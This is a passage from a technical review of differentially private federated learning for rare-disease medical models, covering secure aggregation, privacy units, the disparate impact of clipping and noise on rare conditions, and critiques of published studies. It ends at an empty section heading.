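Shared noise avoids the penalty only while secure aggregation works. If the server could read the individual updates, each would carry noise of only σC/√M, and the guarantee for that hospital's patients would weaken from μ to √M·μ. With 16 hospitals and μ = 1, it would weaken to 4, and Dong and colleagues already regard a value of 3 as basically not private.

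The cryptography also restricts the kind of noise hospitals can add. In a common form of secure aggregation, hospitals add random masks to their updates that cancel out in the total, and the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. Gaussian noise isn't made of whole numbers, so Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, have each participant round its update and add noise from a whole-number version of the normal distribution. The sum of this noise doesn't have exactly the same kind of distribution, but they proved that the difference is tiny with suitable settings. In their experiments on handwriting and text, 16 bits per number were enough to perform nearly as well as noise added centrally.

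Each hospital can subtract its own share of the noise from the total, so privacy is weaker against other hospitals than against the server. Malekzadeh and colleagues calculated that, with M hospitals, a privacy budget of ε against the server becomes ε·√(M/(M − 1)) against another hospital. The increase is 5% with ten hospitals and 41% with two, the number that trained the model for collagen VI-related dystrophies.

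Hospitals can also collude. If T of the M hospitals subtract their own shares of the noise, the remaining noise has only (M − T)/M of the intended variance. A hospital that drops out without adding its share has a similar effect. *Secure Summation via Subset Sums* (2019) sets out the remedy, which is to divide the intended variance by the number of honest participants instead of by the number of all participants. To withstand four colluding hospitals out of 16, each hospital adds 1/12 of the variance instead of 1/16, which raises the standard deviation of the total by 15%. To withstand all 15 others, each has to add the full noise, and the √M penalty returns. Sharing the noise therefore keeps the total low only because patients trust most of the hospitals.

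Federations can also divide the server's role among several independent servers. In the protocol of *Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data* (2017), participants add their noise and split the result into blinded pieces for the servers, each of which adds up the pieces it receives. Only the servers' combined results reveal the total. The shortcut of having all participants generate the same noise from one secret starting number, or seed, does not work. Kairouz and colleagues point out that a single curious participant could then reconstruct the noise and remove it.

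Shared noise is also hard to combine with federated averaging, in which hospitals train for many steps between exchanges. After one local step, a hospital's model contains only that hospital's small share of the noise, and the next step starts from this underprotected model. Malekzadeh and colleagues argue that standard privacy accounting may then fail, so their hospitals exchange updates after every step. Exchanging this often requires more communication, and they saw accuracy rise by about 3% when hospitals took more than one step between exchanges.

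A privacy budget from a federated study means little unless the study states who adds the noise and whom the guarantee protects against. Many studies omit even basic details. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 29 applications of DP-SGD, nine of them federated, and could find no accounting method for five of those nine.

### One image, one patient or one hospital

The unit of privacy determines what counts as a neighbouring dataset. Standard DP-SGD protects one record, because it clips each record's gradient separately. If a patient has eight scans in the training set, removing the patient can shift the summed gradient by as much as 8C instead of C, so a guarantee of μ = 0.5 for each scan weakens to μ = 4 for the patient.

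Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) show in *ULDP-FL* how misleading a privacy budget for single records can be. For a typical long training run, they calculated ε = 2.85 for one record and 2,100 for 32 records. Much of that increase comes from a loose conversion formula. For the same run, Bu and colleagues' approximation gives μ of about 0.64 for one record and about 20 for 32 records. The latter corresponds to an ε of around 300, which still provides no meaningful protection.

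A hospital can clip all of a patient's records jointly, so that together they contribute at most C. This is harder across hospitals, because patients with rare diseases often go from a local hospital to a specialised centre, and both may enter them in the same training run. If neither knows about the other's records, each allows the patient a contribution of C. The patient's guarantee is then 2μ with shared noise, but √2·μ against the server if each site adds full noise, because the two updates have independent noise.

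When a patient has records at several hospitals, Kato and colleagues divide the patient's total privacy allowance among those hospitals, so that the guarantee covers all of the patient's records, however many there are. The method assumes that the hospitals have already linked their records and share patient identifiers. For a rare disease, a list of those identifiers is itself sensitive. Other work assumes that a patient's records are not spread across hospitals. *DP-Hype* requires each person to contribute data to only one participant, and Ünal and colleagues note that a patient typically belongs to one hospital.

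Hospital-level protection hides whether a hospital took part, by clipping each hospital's whole update to C and adding enough noise to mask any one of them. This covers all of a patient's records, and all members of a family, as long as one hospital treats them. But learning now depends on the number of hospitals rather than patients, because a centre with 40 patients and a clinic with one can each contribute at most C. For a model with 1,000 parameters and μ = 1, a pattern that 10,000 participating phones share has a signal-to-noise ratio of up to 316. The ratio is at most 0.5 for a pattern that 16 hospitals share, and less than 0.1 for one that appears in only three.

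Recruiting more hospitals would help, but hospital federations usually have only 2 to 100 members, according to Kato and colleagues. The European Reference Networks include 375 hospitals across all rare conditions, and only a few will treat any one of the rarest. Random sampling adds no protection because, as Liu and colleagues note, all hospitals typically take part in every round. They also point out that laws may require hospitals to disclose their participation, in which case some of what hospital-level noise hides would already be public.

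Patient-level protection is the natural choice for rare diseases because it directly covers the person at risk and lets every patient contribute to the signal. However, it requires reliably identifying which records belong to the same person.

### Relatives and the limits of patient-level protection

Patient-level protection covers one family member at a time. For k relatives together, as for any group of k patients, the guarantee weakens from μ to kμ. With μ = 0.5, an attacker who accepts a 5% false-positive rate can detect an individual patient's participation at most 13% of the time. For four relatives together, kμ is 2 and the limit is 64%.

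Using ε and δ can make the loss of privacy for a group look even worse. An algorithm with budget (ε, δ) for one person satisfies (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ) for k people. For four relatives, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ become ε = 4 and δ of about 0.0008. With the same initial δ, ε = 3 becomes ε = 12 and δ rises to about 0.32, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. If the noise is Gaussian, it is better to multiply μ by k and then convert to ε and δ.

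These worst-case limits assume that the relatives' gradients all point in the same direction. In a model trained on faces, the gradients of identical twins with the same syndrome may nearly align, while those of cousins with different symptoms probably will not. Nobody can rely on such differences for protection, however, because the attacker may know which features the family shares.

Relatives who never contributed data are better protected. If only one of two sisters is in the training set, the ordinary guarantee of μ limits what an attacker can learn about the absent sister from the other's record.

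The simplest precaution is for the federation to decide in advance how large a family group to protect and divide μ by that number. Protecting groups of four reduces accuracy as much as cutting the cohort to a quarter of its size. The hospitals could instead clip each family's contributions jointly, which preserves more of the contribution from patients without relatives in the study but requires knowing who is related to whom.

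### Attacks on hospitals, and metric privacy

Participants can try to find out which other hospitals contributed, which is called a client inference attack (Sáinz-Pardo Díaz, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2026, *Metric-privacy-inspired noise calibration in federated learning*). In the paper's example, a pharmaceutical company in a federation wants to know whether a certain hospital also takes part. The company collects data resembling the hospital's and checks how well the shared model performs on it. A successful attack does not identify a patient, but it shows the company where to look, and the search is much narrower if only a few people at a specialised centre have a syndrome.

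The experiment used brain scans of people with and without dementia, divided among three simulated participants. The target was a participant with an unusual mix of diagnoses. The attacker held copies of 10% of the target's training images, with random noise added to the pixels, and measured the model's error on these copies in each of 20 rounds. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues then compared a training run that included the target with one that did not.

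| Noise added by the server | Attack AUROC | Model accuracy with the target included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | 94.8% |
| Standard | 0.397 | 63.7% |
| Adjusted for distance | 0.493 | 79.4% |

The AUROC here is the probability that a score from the run with the target exceeds one from the run without it, and 0.5 is chance. Both kinds of noise reduced the attack's AUROC to about 0.5. The evidence is weak, because each condition had only two runs of 20 scores each, and scores from successive rounds are not independent. The attack was also simple and only observed the model.

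The distance adjustment is inspired by metric privacy, a relaxation of differential privacy. Metric privacy allows the probability of an outcome to differ by a factor of up to e^(ε·d(x, x′)), where d(x, x′) is the distance between inputs x and x′, whereas standard differential privacy sets the same limit for all neighbouring datasets. With ε = 1, the probability may differ by a factor of up to 1.11 for inputs at a distance of 0.1, and up to 148 for inputs at a distance of 5. A person who resembles many others is hard to pick out, and metric privacy needs less noise than the standard guarantee.

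Metric privacy gives outliers weaker protection. This may be acceptable for a location service that hides someone's exact address but reveals the city. However, a patient with a distinctive syndrome may be far from everyone else in the data, and so may a hospital that specialises in it. Such patients therefore get a weaker guarantee than others, even though they are already easier to recognise.

Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues use metric privacy only as a guide for setting the noise and claim no formal guarantee of it. In each round, the server measures the largest distance between any two participants' models and divides the standard deviation of the noise by it. They write that distances above 1 lead to more noise, but dividing by a larger number gives less noise. A hospital whose model differs strongly from the others' would therefore reduce the noise in the round when it stands out most.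 The distance also depends on the patients' data, so the amount of noise can leak information. The better accuracy may simply reflect weaker noise, and Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues state that they did not intend a fair comparison with the standard method.

Even the standard noise in this experiment gave no useful formal guarantee. The noise multiplier was 0.01, which gives a μ of about 450 for a hospital over 20 rounds. With four participants, the model failed to converge at multipliers of 0.05 and 0.1, although even 0.1 would have meant a μ of about 45. With so few hospitals, the researchers could stop this particular attack but could not come near a hospital-level guarantee that would hold against a better attack.

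### What federated GestaltMatcher protects

The federated version of GestaltMatcher, which Ünal and colleagues built to diagnose rare syndromes from faces, uses masks that cancel out exactly. The masks protect data on the way to the server but leave the finished model unchanged. The system does not use differential privacy, which Ünal and colleagues mention only as a possible future addition.

It works in three stages.

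1. The hospitals train a shared encoder, a network that turns a face into a list of numbers. Before sending its model to the server, each hospital adds a random mask, and the masks nearly cancel in the average. One mask remains, so the server cannot read the shared model either. The hospitals know this mask and remove it.
2. Each hospital encodes its patients' faces, masks the results and sends them to the server. The masking lets the server calculate how similar any two faces are without seeing the encodings.
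3. To diagnose a new patient, a hospital sends a masked encoding, and the server looks for the most similar faces in this collection, the gallery. It can then return the syndromes of the closest matches.

The gallery lets the system handle syndromes with too few images for training. Those with fewer than seven images appeared only in the gallery and the tests. With eight simulated hospitals and a gallery of all syndromes, the closest match was correct for 49% of patients with one of the 204 training syndromes and for 24% of those with a syndrome left out of training. For the left-out syndromes, the correct syndrome was among the 30 closest matches in 58% of cases. The centralised version also did poorly on them, so federation was not the main cause of the low accuracy.

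Accuracy on the 204 training syndromes, with no other syndromes in the gallery, fell only from 50% to 48% when each syndrome occurred at just one of eight hospitals. But a hospital-level privacy guarantee would ruin accuracy in that situation, because everything the encoder learned about a syndrome would come from the one hospital whose contribution the noise had to hide.

Frequent exchanges between hospitals mattered more. Accuracy on the training syndromes fell to 37% when the hospitals averaged their models only once, after 50 passes through the data. Every exchange also gives each hospital another noise-free copy of the shared model.

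The protections thus leave several routes open:

- Any participating hospital can run a membership inference attack on the encoder. The security analysis considers such attacks by the server, which never sees the encoder, but not by the hospitals, which do. Hospitals that join later also receive it.
- All masks for the training stage come from one shared seed. A single hospital that passed it to the server would expose every other hospital's model. Ünal and colleagues assume that nobody colludes.
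- The server receives every patient's diagnosis in readable form, along with the similarity of each pair of faces. Ünal and colleagues do not treat diagnoses as private. If a hospital has only one patient with a syndrome, though, the name of the hospital and the diagnosis may be enough to identify that person.

Ünal and colleagues showed why the encodings themselves need masks. They trained a second network to turn encodings back into faces, and the reconstructed faces revealed characteristics such as gender. The patients who would benefit most from a match were also the easiest to recognise, because in some extreme cases their features were so distinctive that even an imperfect reconstruction could identify them.

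Adding noise to the training would close the first route but not the others. If each of 16 hospitals added the full noise, seven images of a syndrome would have the influence of fewer than two. If the hospitals shared the noise between them, the seven images would keep their full influence, but the hospitals could not generate the noise from a common seed as they do the masks. Neither design would protect patients with the rarest syndromes, because their images are in the gallery and never enter training. If a submitted photograph almost exactly matches one in the gallery, whoever runs the server can tell that the person is there and what their diagnosis is. Limiting that risk would require separate protection for the search results, which are useful because they depend on one or two similar patients.

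## Why clipping and noise can cost rare conditions more than common ones

The ratio kμ/√d compares a cohort's largest possible influence on a model with the noise. It does not account for how much clipping shrinks each patient's gradient, or for the direction in which other patients' gradients move the model. Both tend to disadvantage rare conditions, because the largest gradients, which clipping shrinks most, usually come from cases the model still predicts poorly. Researchers use the term disparate impact when adding privacy lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others.

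### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) reported the earliest measurements of this effect for DP-SGD in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. In their most detailed experiment, on handwritten digits, they cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500, kept about 6,000 of each other digit and trained a network with ε = 6.23. Accuracy on the 8s fell from 97% without differential privacy to 77% with it, while accuracy on the 2s fell from 99% to 98%. They also tested clipping and noise separately.

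| Training | Average gradient of the 8s | Accuracy on the 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 passes | 97% |
| Clipping only | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 passes | 93% |
| Noise only | High at first, then a quick fall | 93% |
| Both | 170 at first, 110 after 60 passes | 77% |

Neither clipping nor noise did much harm alone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that without clipping, the gradients from the 8s were large enough to outweigh the noise. Without noise, even clipped gradients could adjust parts of the network that the other digits did not use. With both, the full noise was added to clipped gradients, and the network was still far from fitting the 8s when training ended. With only 50 examples of the digit, it could not learn the 8s at any ε below 10.

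The signal-to-noise formula for random batches, kq√T/(σ√d), puts these cases in the same order. For this network of 431,000 parameters, the highest possible ratio is about 6 for a digit with 6,000 images, 0.5 for one with 500 and 0.05 for one with 50.

Private training also reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of 30,000 training images, and on tweets in African-American English. The tweets are weak evidence about real language, because the researchers made the task easier by giving about 90% of them an emoji that hinted at the answer. In a set of wildlife photographs, small classes generally lost more accuracy, but the private model did well on reptiles despite having relatively few photographs of them.

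One federated experiment trained a model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The private versions nearly matched the ordinary model's overall accuracy but did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. Popular words account for most correct predictions, so this loss barely lowered the overall figure. A hospital federation that reports only overall accuracy could similarly miss a drop in accuracy for a rare syndrome.

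### How clipping turns the average

Suppose a batch contains 98 patients with common conditions and two with a rare one. The model already fits the common conditions fairly well, so each of the 98 has the gradient (1, 0). The other two each have the gradient (0, 49). The sum is (98, 98), and a step based on it helps both groups. Clipping to a norm of C = 1 leaves the 98 short gradients alone and reduces the two long ones to (0, 1). The sum becomes (98, 2), which is only about one degree away from the common patients' gradients.

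Clipping also changes where training settles. Without clipping, training settles where the gradients cancel, for example when 98 patients with a common condition pull a parameter one way with gradients of length 1 and two patients with a rare condition pull it the other way with gradients of length 49. Clipping every gradient to length 1 reduces the rare patients' total pull from 98 to 2, so the parameter keeps moving in the direction that favours the common condition, and more training steps cannot correct this bias.

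Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, tested separately how clipping changes the length and the direction of the summed gradient. They trained two networks without noise on a set of handwritten digits that had few 8s, applying only clipping's change in length to one and only its change in direction to the other. Accuracy on the 8s was 93.5% when only the length changed and 84.1% when only the direction changed, compared with 99.0% and 96.8% on the 2s. Shortening the gradient does less harm because a higher learning rate can make up for it.

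In their main digit experiment with noise, 8s made up about 1% of the training images. At ε = 5.9, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 26.3% on the 8s and from 98.0% to 89.0% on the 2s. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had measured 77% accuracy on similarly rare 8s, with the same noise multiplier and nearly the same privacy budget but a different network. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the network and the training settings, and neither figure is much use for predicting the loss at a hospital.

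Esipova and colleagues conclude that the turning of the gradient is the most important cause of disparate impact. Their comparison without noise cannot establish this, because it only ranks two effects of clipping. A variant of DP-SGD that largely avoids the turning provides better evidence. It reached 65.5% accuracy on the 8s at the same ε, recovering about two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

To find out which groups clipping harms most, Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, approximated how one training step changes a group's average loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The main clipping term for group a is

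η · ⟨g_a, g − ḡ⟩,

where η is the learning rate, g_a the group's average gradient, g the average over everyone and ḡ that average after clipping. The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is large when clipping has removed the part of the average that would have helped the group. Groups with long gradients are most at risk. In simple models the length grows with the size of the input values, so patients with extreme laboratory results may lose more than others even if their diagnosis is common.

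Tran and colleagues also proved that, for a convex loss, clipping is certain to harm one group more than another under a condition that is sufficient but far from necessary. For a group with 1% of the patients, the condition requires an average gradient about 250 times as long as everyone else's, so a cohort can fail to meet it and still be harmed much more than the majority. Esipova and colleagues found such a case in census data, where they measured a disparity directly even though the condition was not met.

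### What the noise adds

The noise can raise the average loss even though its random shifts average to zero. Esipova and colleagues point out that it adds no bias and that its errors tend to cancel over the course of training. But if a group's loss is lowest at the current value of a parameter, moving the parameter in either direction raises that loss, and the more sharply the loss curves around that value, the larger the increase.

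In Tran and colleagues' approximation, the harm from noise is proportional to σ²C² times the group's total curvature, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives along all the parameters. For a linear classifier, one patient's curvature is

‖x‖² · (1 − Σ_k f_k²),

where x is the patient's data and f_k the probability that the model gives to diagnosis k. With two possible diagnoses, the second factor is 0.5 for a patient at 50:50 and about 0.02 for a patient at 99:1. The same noise therefore does about 25 times as much damage to the borderline patient.

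When a rare disease closely resembles a common one, the model needs to learn less from the few patients who have the rare disease. But those patients are also more likely to lie near the boundary between the two diagnoses, where a small amount of noise can change the predicted diagnosis.

### When training ends too early

Models often get worse at recognising a minority class before they get better. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call this the minority initial drop. Early in training, every patient's gradient is large, and the majority's gradients add up to a much larger total than the minority's because the majority has more patients.

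Let R be the length of the majority's total gradient divided by that of the minority's, and α the angle between the two. A small step without clipping or noise lowers the minority's loss only if

1 + R · cos α > 0.

If the totals have equal length, this holds at any angle below 180°. With R = 60, it holds only up to about 91°. At 100°, cos α is about −0.17, so with R = 60 the left side is about −9.4 and the minority's loss rises. That loss starts to fall only when the majority's gradient shrinks enough to bring R below about 5.8.

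Francazi and colleagues observed the drop in an image task with 60 majority examples for each minority example. The network soon recognised every majority example, while its accuracy on the minority class stayed at zero. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports the same pattern in most of its datasets and little effect in a few. It attributes part of the difficulty in one dataset to the fact that only 7 of the 281 cases were in the minority class.

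Random batches make learning harder still, because a batch with two minority examples gives only a rough estimate of the direction that would help the whole class. Using all patients in every step avoids this problem, but Francazi and colleagues showed that the drop still occurs.

Clipping can prolong the drop. In an example with 60 common patients for each rare one, every gradient starts at length 10, and all gradients within a group point the same way. When the common patients' gradients have shrunk to 0.5 and the rare patient's is still 10, the common patients' combined gradient is 3 times as long as the rare patient's in ordinary training (R = 3). Clipping at C = 1 shortens the rare patient's gradient to 1 and leaves the common patients' gradients unchanged, so R is 30. If the two groups' gradients are 100° apart, the rare patient's loss is already falling at this point in ordinary training,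 but with clipping it keeps rising until the common patients' gradients are shorter than 0.1.

Private training may have to stop before that. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) warn in *INO-SGD* that the privacy budget can run out during the drop, especially in difficult tasks. They found that when people choose different privacy budgets, those who choose stronger protection can suffer the same drop even if the groups are equally large.

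If all patients take part in every step, a federation can take four times as many steps at the same μ by doubling the noise in each. Longer training did not close the gap in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit experiment, so the limit on steps cannot fully explain it.

### When accuracy requires memorising single patients

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes an argument that applies to any training algorithm, including one that might avoid the problems of clipping. The paper treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, each as specific as one bird species photographed from one angle. A medical equivalent might be patients with one variant of a syndrome.

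In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations appear only once. Some are so rare that the model will hardly ever be given another case from them. Others make up about 1/n of all cases, so learning from the one example will help with future cases. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, so the algorithm has to memorise the labels of all the single examples, including the useless ones, to do well on the subpopulations that will recur.

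Feldman defines memorisation as the difference between two probabilities: that the model labels a training example correctly, and that it would do so after training without that example. Differential privacy limits this difference directly. If the best guess from everyone else's data is right with probability p, a private algorithm's answer is right with probability at most

e^ε · p + δ.

Suppose one patient in the training data has one of 204 syndromes, the number in the GestaltMatcher experiments, and the other patients' data don't indicate which one. The probability p of guessing the syndrome without that patient's data is then 1/204. With ε = 1 and negligible δ, the trained model can predict it correctly with a probability of at most 1.3%. If k patients share the syndrome, group privacy replaces ε with kε. The limit rises to 73% for five patients and exceeds 100% for six, so it no longer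 restricts the model's accuracy on that syndrome.

The bound no longer rules out learning from six patients, but DP-SGD with a large network needs far more. The bound also weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8 it sets no limit even for a single patient, so differential privacy rules out this kind of memorisation only when ε is small.

Overall accuracy can fall substantially if much of the data is rare. Feldman gives the example of 50,000 subpopulations in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. The best possible error with ten classes is about 15%, and an algorithm that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

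Privacy adds more error for smaller groups. In another calculation, with 5,000 subpopulations and an ε of about 1.8, it adds 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points for one with 10,000.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Each subpopulation has one correct label and hardly overlaps with others.
- The algorithm does not know in advance how common each subpopulation is, and those with frequencies near 1/n together make up a substantial share of the data.
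- Other subpopulations reveal little about the label.
- Learning one example improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation.

The third assumption is the most doubtful for rare diseases. Features shared by related syndromes, or pretraining on public data, would raise p and weaken the bound. The last assumption may also fail if patients with the same diagnosis look very different from each other.

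Some experiments outside medicine support this theory. In later work with Chiyuan Zhang, Feldman found that removing memorised examples from image datasets lowered accuracy significantly, and that many of these examples helped a network classify a similar, unusual test image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also cites support from text data but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorised rare features may also help a model handle new combinations of them.

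### Accurate overall, poor on the minority

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, used a similar model of the data to study fairness. They proved that for ε below 1.11, there are data distributions on which a private algorithm has an overall error of at most 2.5% but an error on the minority at least 50 percentage points higher. The minority consists of many tiny subpopulations, and the algorithm makes no mistakes on any subpopulation that appears more than once. The theorem does not establish that medical data resembles these distributions.

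A second result is that a private algorithm must often misclassify any subpopulation with fewer than about (ln 2)/ε examples, provided δ is small and the other data gives no information about the label. At ε = 0.1, this covers subpopulations with up to five examples. If two labels are equally likely, the error rate on these subpopulations exceeds one in six. At ε = 1, the threshold is below one example, so the result matters only for very strict privacy budgets.

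Very strict privacy can also reduce the accuracy gap between groups, because the model then fails on the majority too. Sanyal and colleagues proved this and observed it in experiments. A small accuracy gap between common and rare conditions is therefore a good result only if the model is useful for both.

How much accuracy a group loses depends on more than its size. Sanyal and colleagues divided a set of celebrity photographs into small groups in two ways, each time using 11 recorded attributes. Group sizes were similar in both divisions, but private training caused a large loss for the small groups in only one of them. Tran and colleagues also found that a group's share of the data was not a main factor in their experiments. That share did matter a great deal in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit experiment, where they varied only the number of 8s. A federation cannot predict a cohort's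 loss from k alone, because the loss also depends on how unusual the patients are and how closely they resemble patients with another diagnosis.

### How far the incompatibility result reaches

In 2019 Rachel Cummings and colleagues proved that differential privacy can be incompatible with equal opportunity, a fairness criterion that requires a classifier to have the same true-positive rate in every group. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) summarises the result as showing that no classifier can satisfy both (ε, 0)-differential privacy and equal opportunity and also be more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer.

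The difficulty comes from requiring both δ = 0 and exact fairness every time. With δ = 0, replacing one record cannot make a possible output impossible. Replacing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, so every classifier the algorithm might produce from one dataset is also possible for all the others. If the algorithm must never produce an unfair classifier, each possible classifier has to be fair for every population, and in general only constant classifiers are.

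The theorem does not apply to DP-SGD, because the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD gives an (ε, δ) guarantee with δ above zero. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) presents private versions of two algorithms that aim for equalised odds, a stricter criterion that also compares false-positive rates. These versions protect sensitive attributes such as race. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* notes that they do not contradict the theorem, since they also allow a positive δ.

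Relaxing only the fairness criterion may not be enough. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) report that a later proof by Sushant Agarwal also covers approximate equal opportunity. Agarwal found an apparent error in the original proof but confirmed its conclusion.

Requiring a classifier to have exactly equal true-positive rates across groups can make it no more accurate than giving everyone the same answer, even without differential privacy. Pinzón and colleagues proved this for some populations in which people with the same recorded features can have different correct labels. In one of their examples, the best classifier is right about 69% of the time, but no classifier with equal true-positive rates is right more than 65% of the time, which is the accuracy of answering "yes" to everyone.

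Exact equality of true-positive rates cannot be measured for a rare disease, because with ten test patients who have it, one more correct diagnosis changes the measured rate by ten percentage points. Hospitals would more reasonably ask whether differential privacy lowers that rate much more for the rare disease than for common ones, and the incompatibility theorem does not cover that question.

### Why the usual remedies for imbalance fail

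Developers often compensate for a small class by giving its examples more weight, but clipping in DP-SGD can cancel the extra weight. Suppose a rare patient's gradient has length 3 and the clipping limit C is 1. A weight of 10 increases the length to 30, but clipping reduces it to 1, as it would have without the weight. Weighting makes a difference only for gradients shorter than C, which usually belong to patients the model already handles well.

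Applying the weight after clipping does increase the patient's influence, to as much as 10C. If the federation keeps the same noise, the privacy guarantee for that patient weakens from μ to 10μ. Raising the noise tenfold preserves the guarantee, but it leaves the rare cohort's signal-to-noise ratio unchanged and cuts everyone else's to a tenth.

Oversampling has the same problem. Ten copies of a patient's record count like ten scans of one patient, so the patient can contribute up to 10C. Clipping the copies jointly would prevent this, but it would also remove the benefit of oversampling. Drawing the patient into batches ten times as often also raises μ about tenfold, or more if there is little noise. Each of these methods would give the weakest protection to patients with rare conditions, whose membership in the training data may reveal the most about them.

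Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also rule out methods that generate artificial examples from existing ones. If a method blends pairs of patient records, for instance, one patient can influence many new examples, so clipping each example does not limit that patient's total effect.

Another approach rescales each class's total gradient to the same length. Francazi and colleagues proved that this can prevent the initial drop in minority-class performance when training uses all examples in every step and no differential privacy. But if a class has only one patient, its rescaled gradient depends entirely on that patient, so developers would have to add enough noise to hide the whole class's contribution.

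Leaving out some of the common patients does not weaken anyone's privacy guarantee. It shortens the majority's gradient, which helps with the angle condition, and does not change the rare cohort's kμ/√d. However, the model then has fewer patients to learn from, both for the common conditions and for the features that all conditions share. Tian and colleagues note that such methods leave part of the privacy budget unused and lower overall accuracy.

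All these corrections also require the federation to know which groups are losing accuracy. *FedPF* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomly changing some patients' recorded group to protect privacy can hide this. With two equally large groups and ε = 1 for the group label, 73% of the labels remain correct, and a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as about 9. If one group contains only 1% of the patients, about 97% of those labelled as its members belong to the other group. The same 20-point difference then appears as less than half a point, which a federation would hardly notice.

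## What federated medical studies with differential privacy have measured

Most federated medical experiments report only overall accuracy, so they cannot show whether the noise added for privacy reduces accuracy more for rare conditions than for common ones. Some found that noise lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point or less, but they used small test sets or privacy budgets that were very large or hard to interpret. The most thorough experiment on small sites used data from 13 cities, and its model stayed accurate only at privacy budgets too large to give meaningful protection.

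Four experiments tested federated training with differential privacy on different kinds of medical data. Adnan, Kalra and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning and differential privacy for medical image analysis*, trained a model to distinguish two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. Haj Fares and Saad (2024), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Medical Imaging*, classified images of blood cells. Hoang (2025), in *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI*, looked for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026), in *HIV-PrivFed*, predicted HIV infection from questionnaires.

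| Study | Sites and data per site | What the noise hides | ε; δ | Accountant | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adnan and colleagues | 4 hospitals, 199–267 slides | One slide | 2.90; 10⁻⁴ | Rényi | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Haj Fares and Saad | 10 simulated hospitals | Unclear | 6; 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | Not named | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Hoang | 2 groups of real sites, about 400 people | A site's parameters | 100 in the first round, then rising; 10⁻⁵ | None for the total | 78.6% | 60.8% |
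| Rahman and colleagues | 13 cities, 59–127 people | One person | 8; 10⁻⁵ | Rényi | AUROC 0.628 | AUROC 0.553 |

Hoang's figure without noise comes from pooled training, and Haj Fares and Saad's from a run with secure aggregation alone.

### Differences too small for the test set

In their review, Mohammadi and colleagues report that the lung-cancer study by Adnan and colleagues reached an accuracy of 82% without privacy, 81% at ε = 2.9 and 78% at ε = 10. This order is odd, because accuracy should not fall as ε grows. The three figures come from two separate comparisons in the study. The 82% is from the main comparison, in which the federated models reached 82.3% both with and without noise. The other two are from a series of runs that varied the clipping norm and the noise. The most accurate run in that series, at 83.2%, also had the strongest privacy (ε = 2.34).

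Chance could explain the difference in accuracy between ε = 2.9 and ε = 10, which amounts to about six slides. The four hospitals had 884 slides in total and used 705 for training, which left about 179 for testing. At an accuracy of 80%, a test of that size has a standard error of three percentage points.

Adnan and colleagues also tested the models on 385 slides from three other hospitals, where accuracy fell as expected with stronger privacy, from 74.8% at ε = 10 to 74.0% at ε = 2.9 and 73.7% at ε = 2.34. The whole drop amounts to only four slides. In the main comparison, adding noise lowered accuracy on the outside slides from 74.1% to 70.7%. But the model that scored 70.7% had the same clipping norm, noise and ε of 2.90 as the one that scored 74.0% in the comparison of ε values, so two results for identical settings differed by almost as much as the results with and without noise. The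 study therefore cannot show whether the privacy guarantee leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it by several points.

Collaboration had a clearer benefit on the hospitals' own test slides, where models trained at a single hospital reached 65% to 71% and the private federated model reached 82.3%. On the outside slides, the best single-hospital model reached 70.1%, about the same as the private federated model.

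Hoang tested on 100 people, half of them healthy and half with Alzheimer's disease or late mild cognitive impairment, which the study counted as Alzheimer's. The best private model reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for pooled training without noise. Hoang suggests that the noise kept the model from overfitting, which may be true, but the difference is about two people. The reported standard deviation of 0.8 points does not show whether the difference would hold for other people, because all five repetitions used the same 100 test subjects.

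Small reversals also appear in studies that follow the expected trend overall. In *An Enhanced Privacy-preserving Federated Few-shot Learning Framework for Respiratory Disease Diagnosis* (2025), accuracy rose from 81.7% at ε = 1 to 85.7% at ε = 16. But recall, the share of true cases the model finds, was higher at ε = 4 (87.8%) than at ε = 8 (84.8%), each with a reported uncertainty of almost three points.

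### The budget a small site really spends

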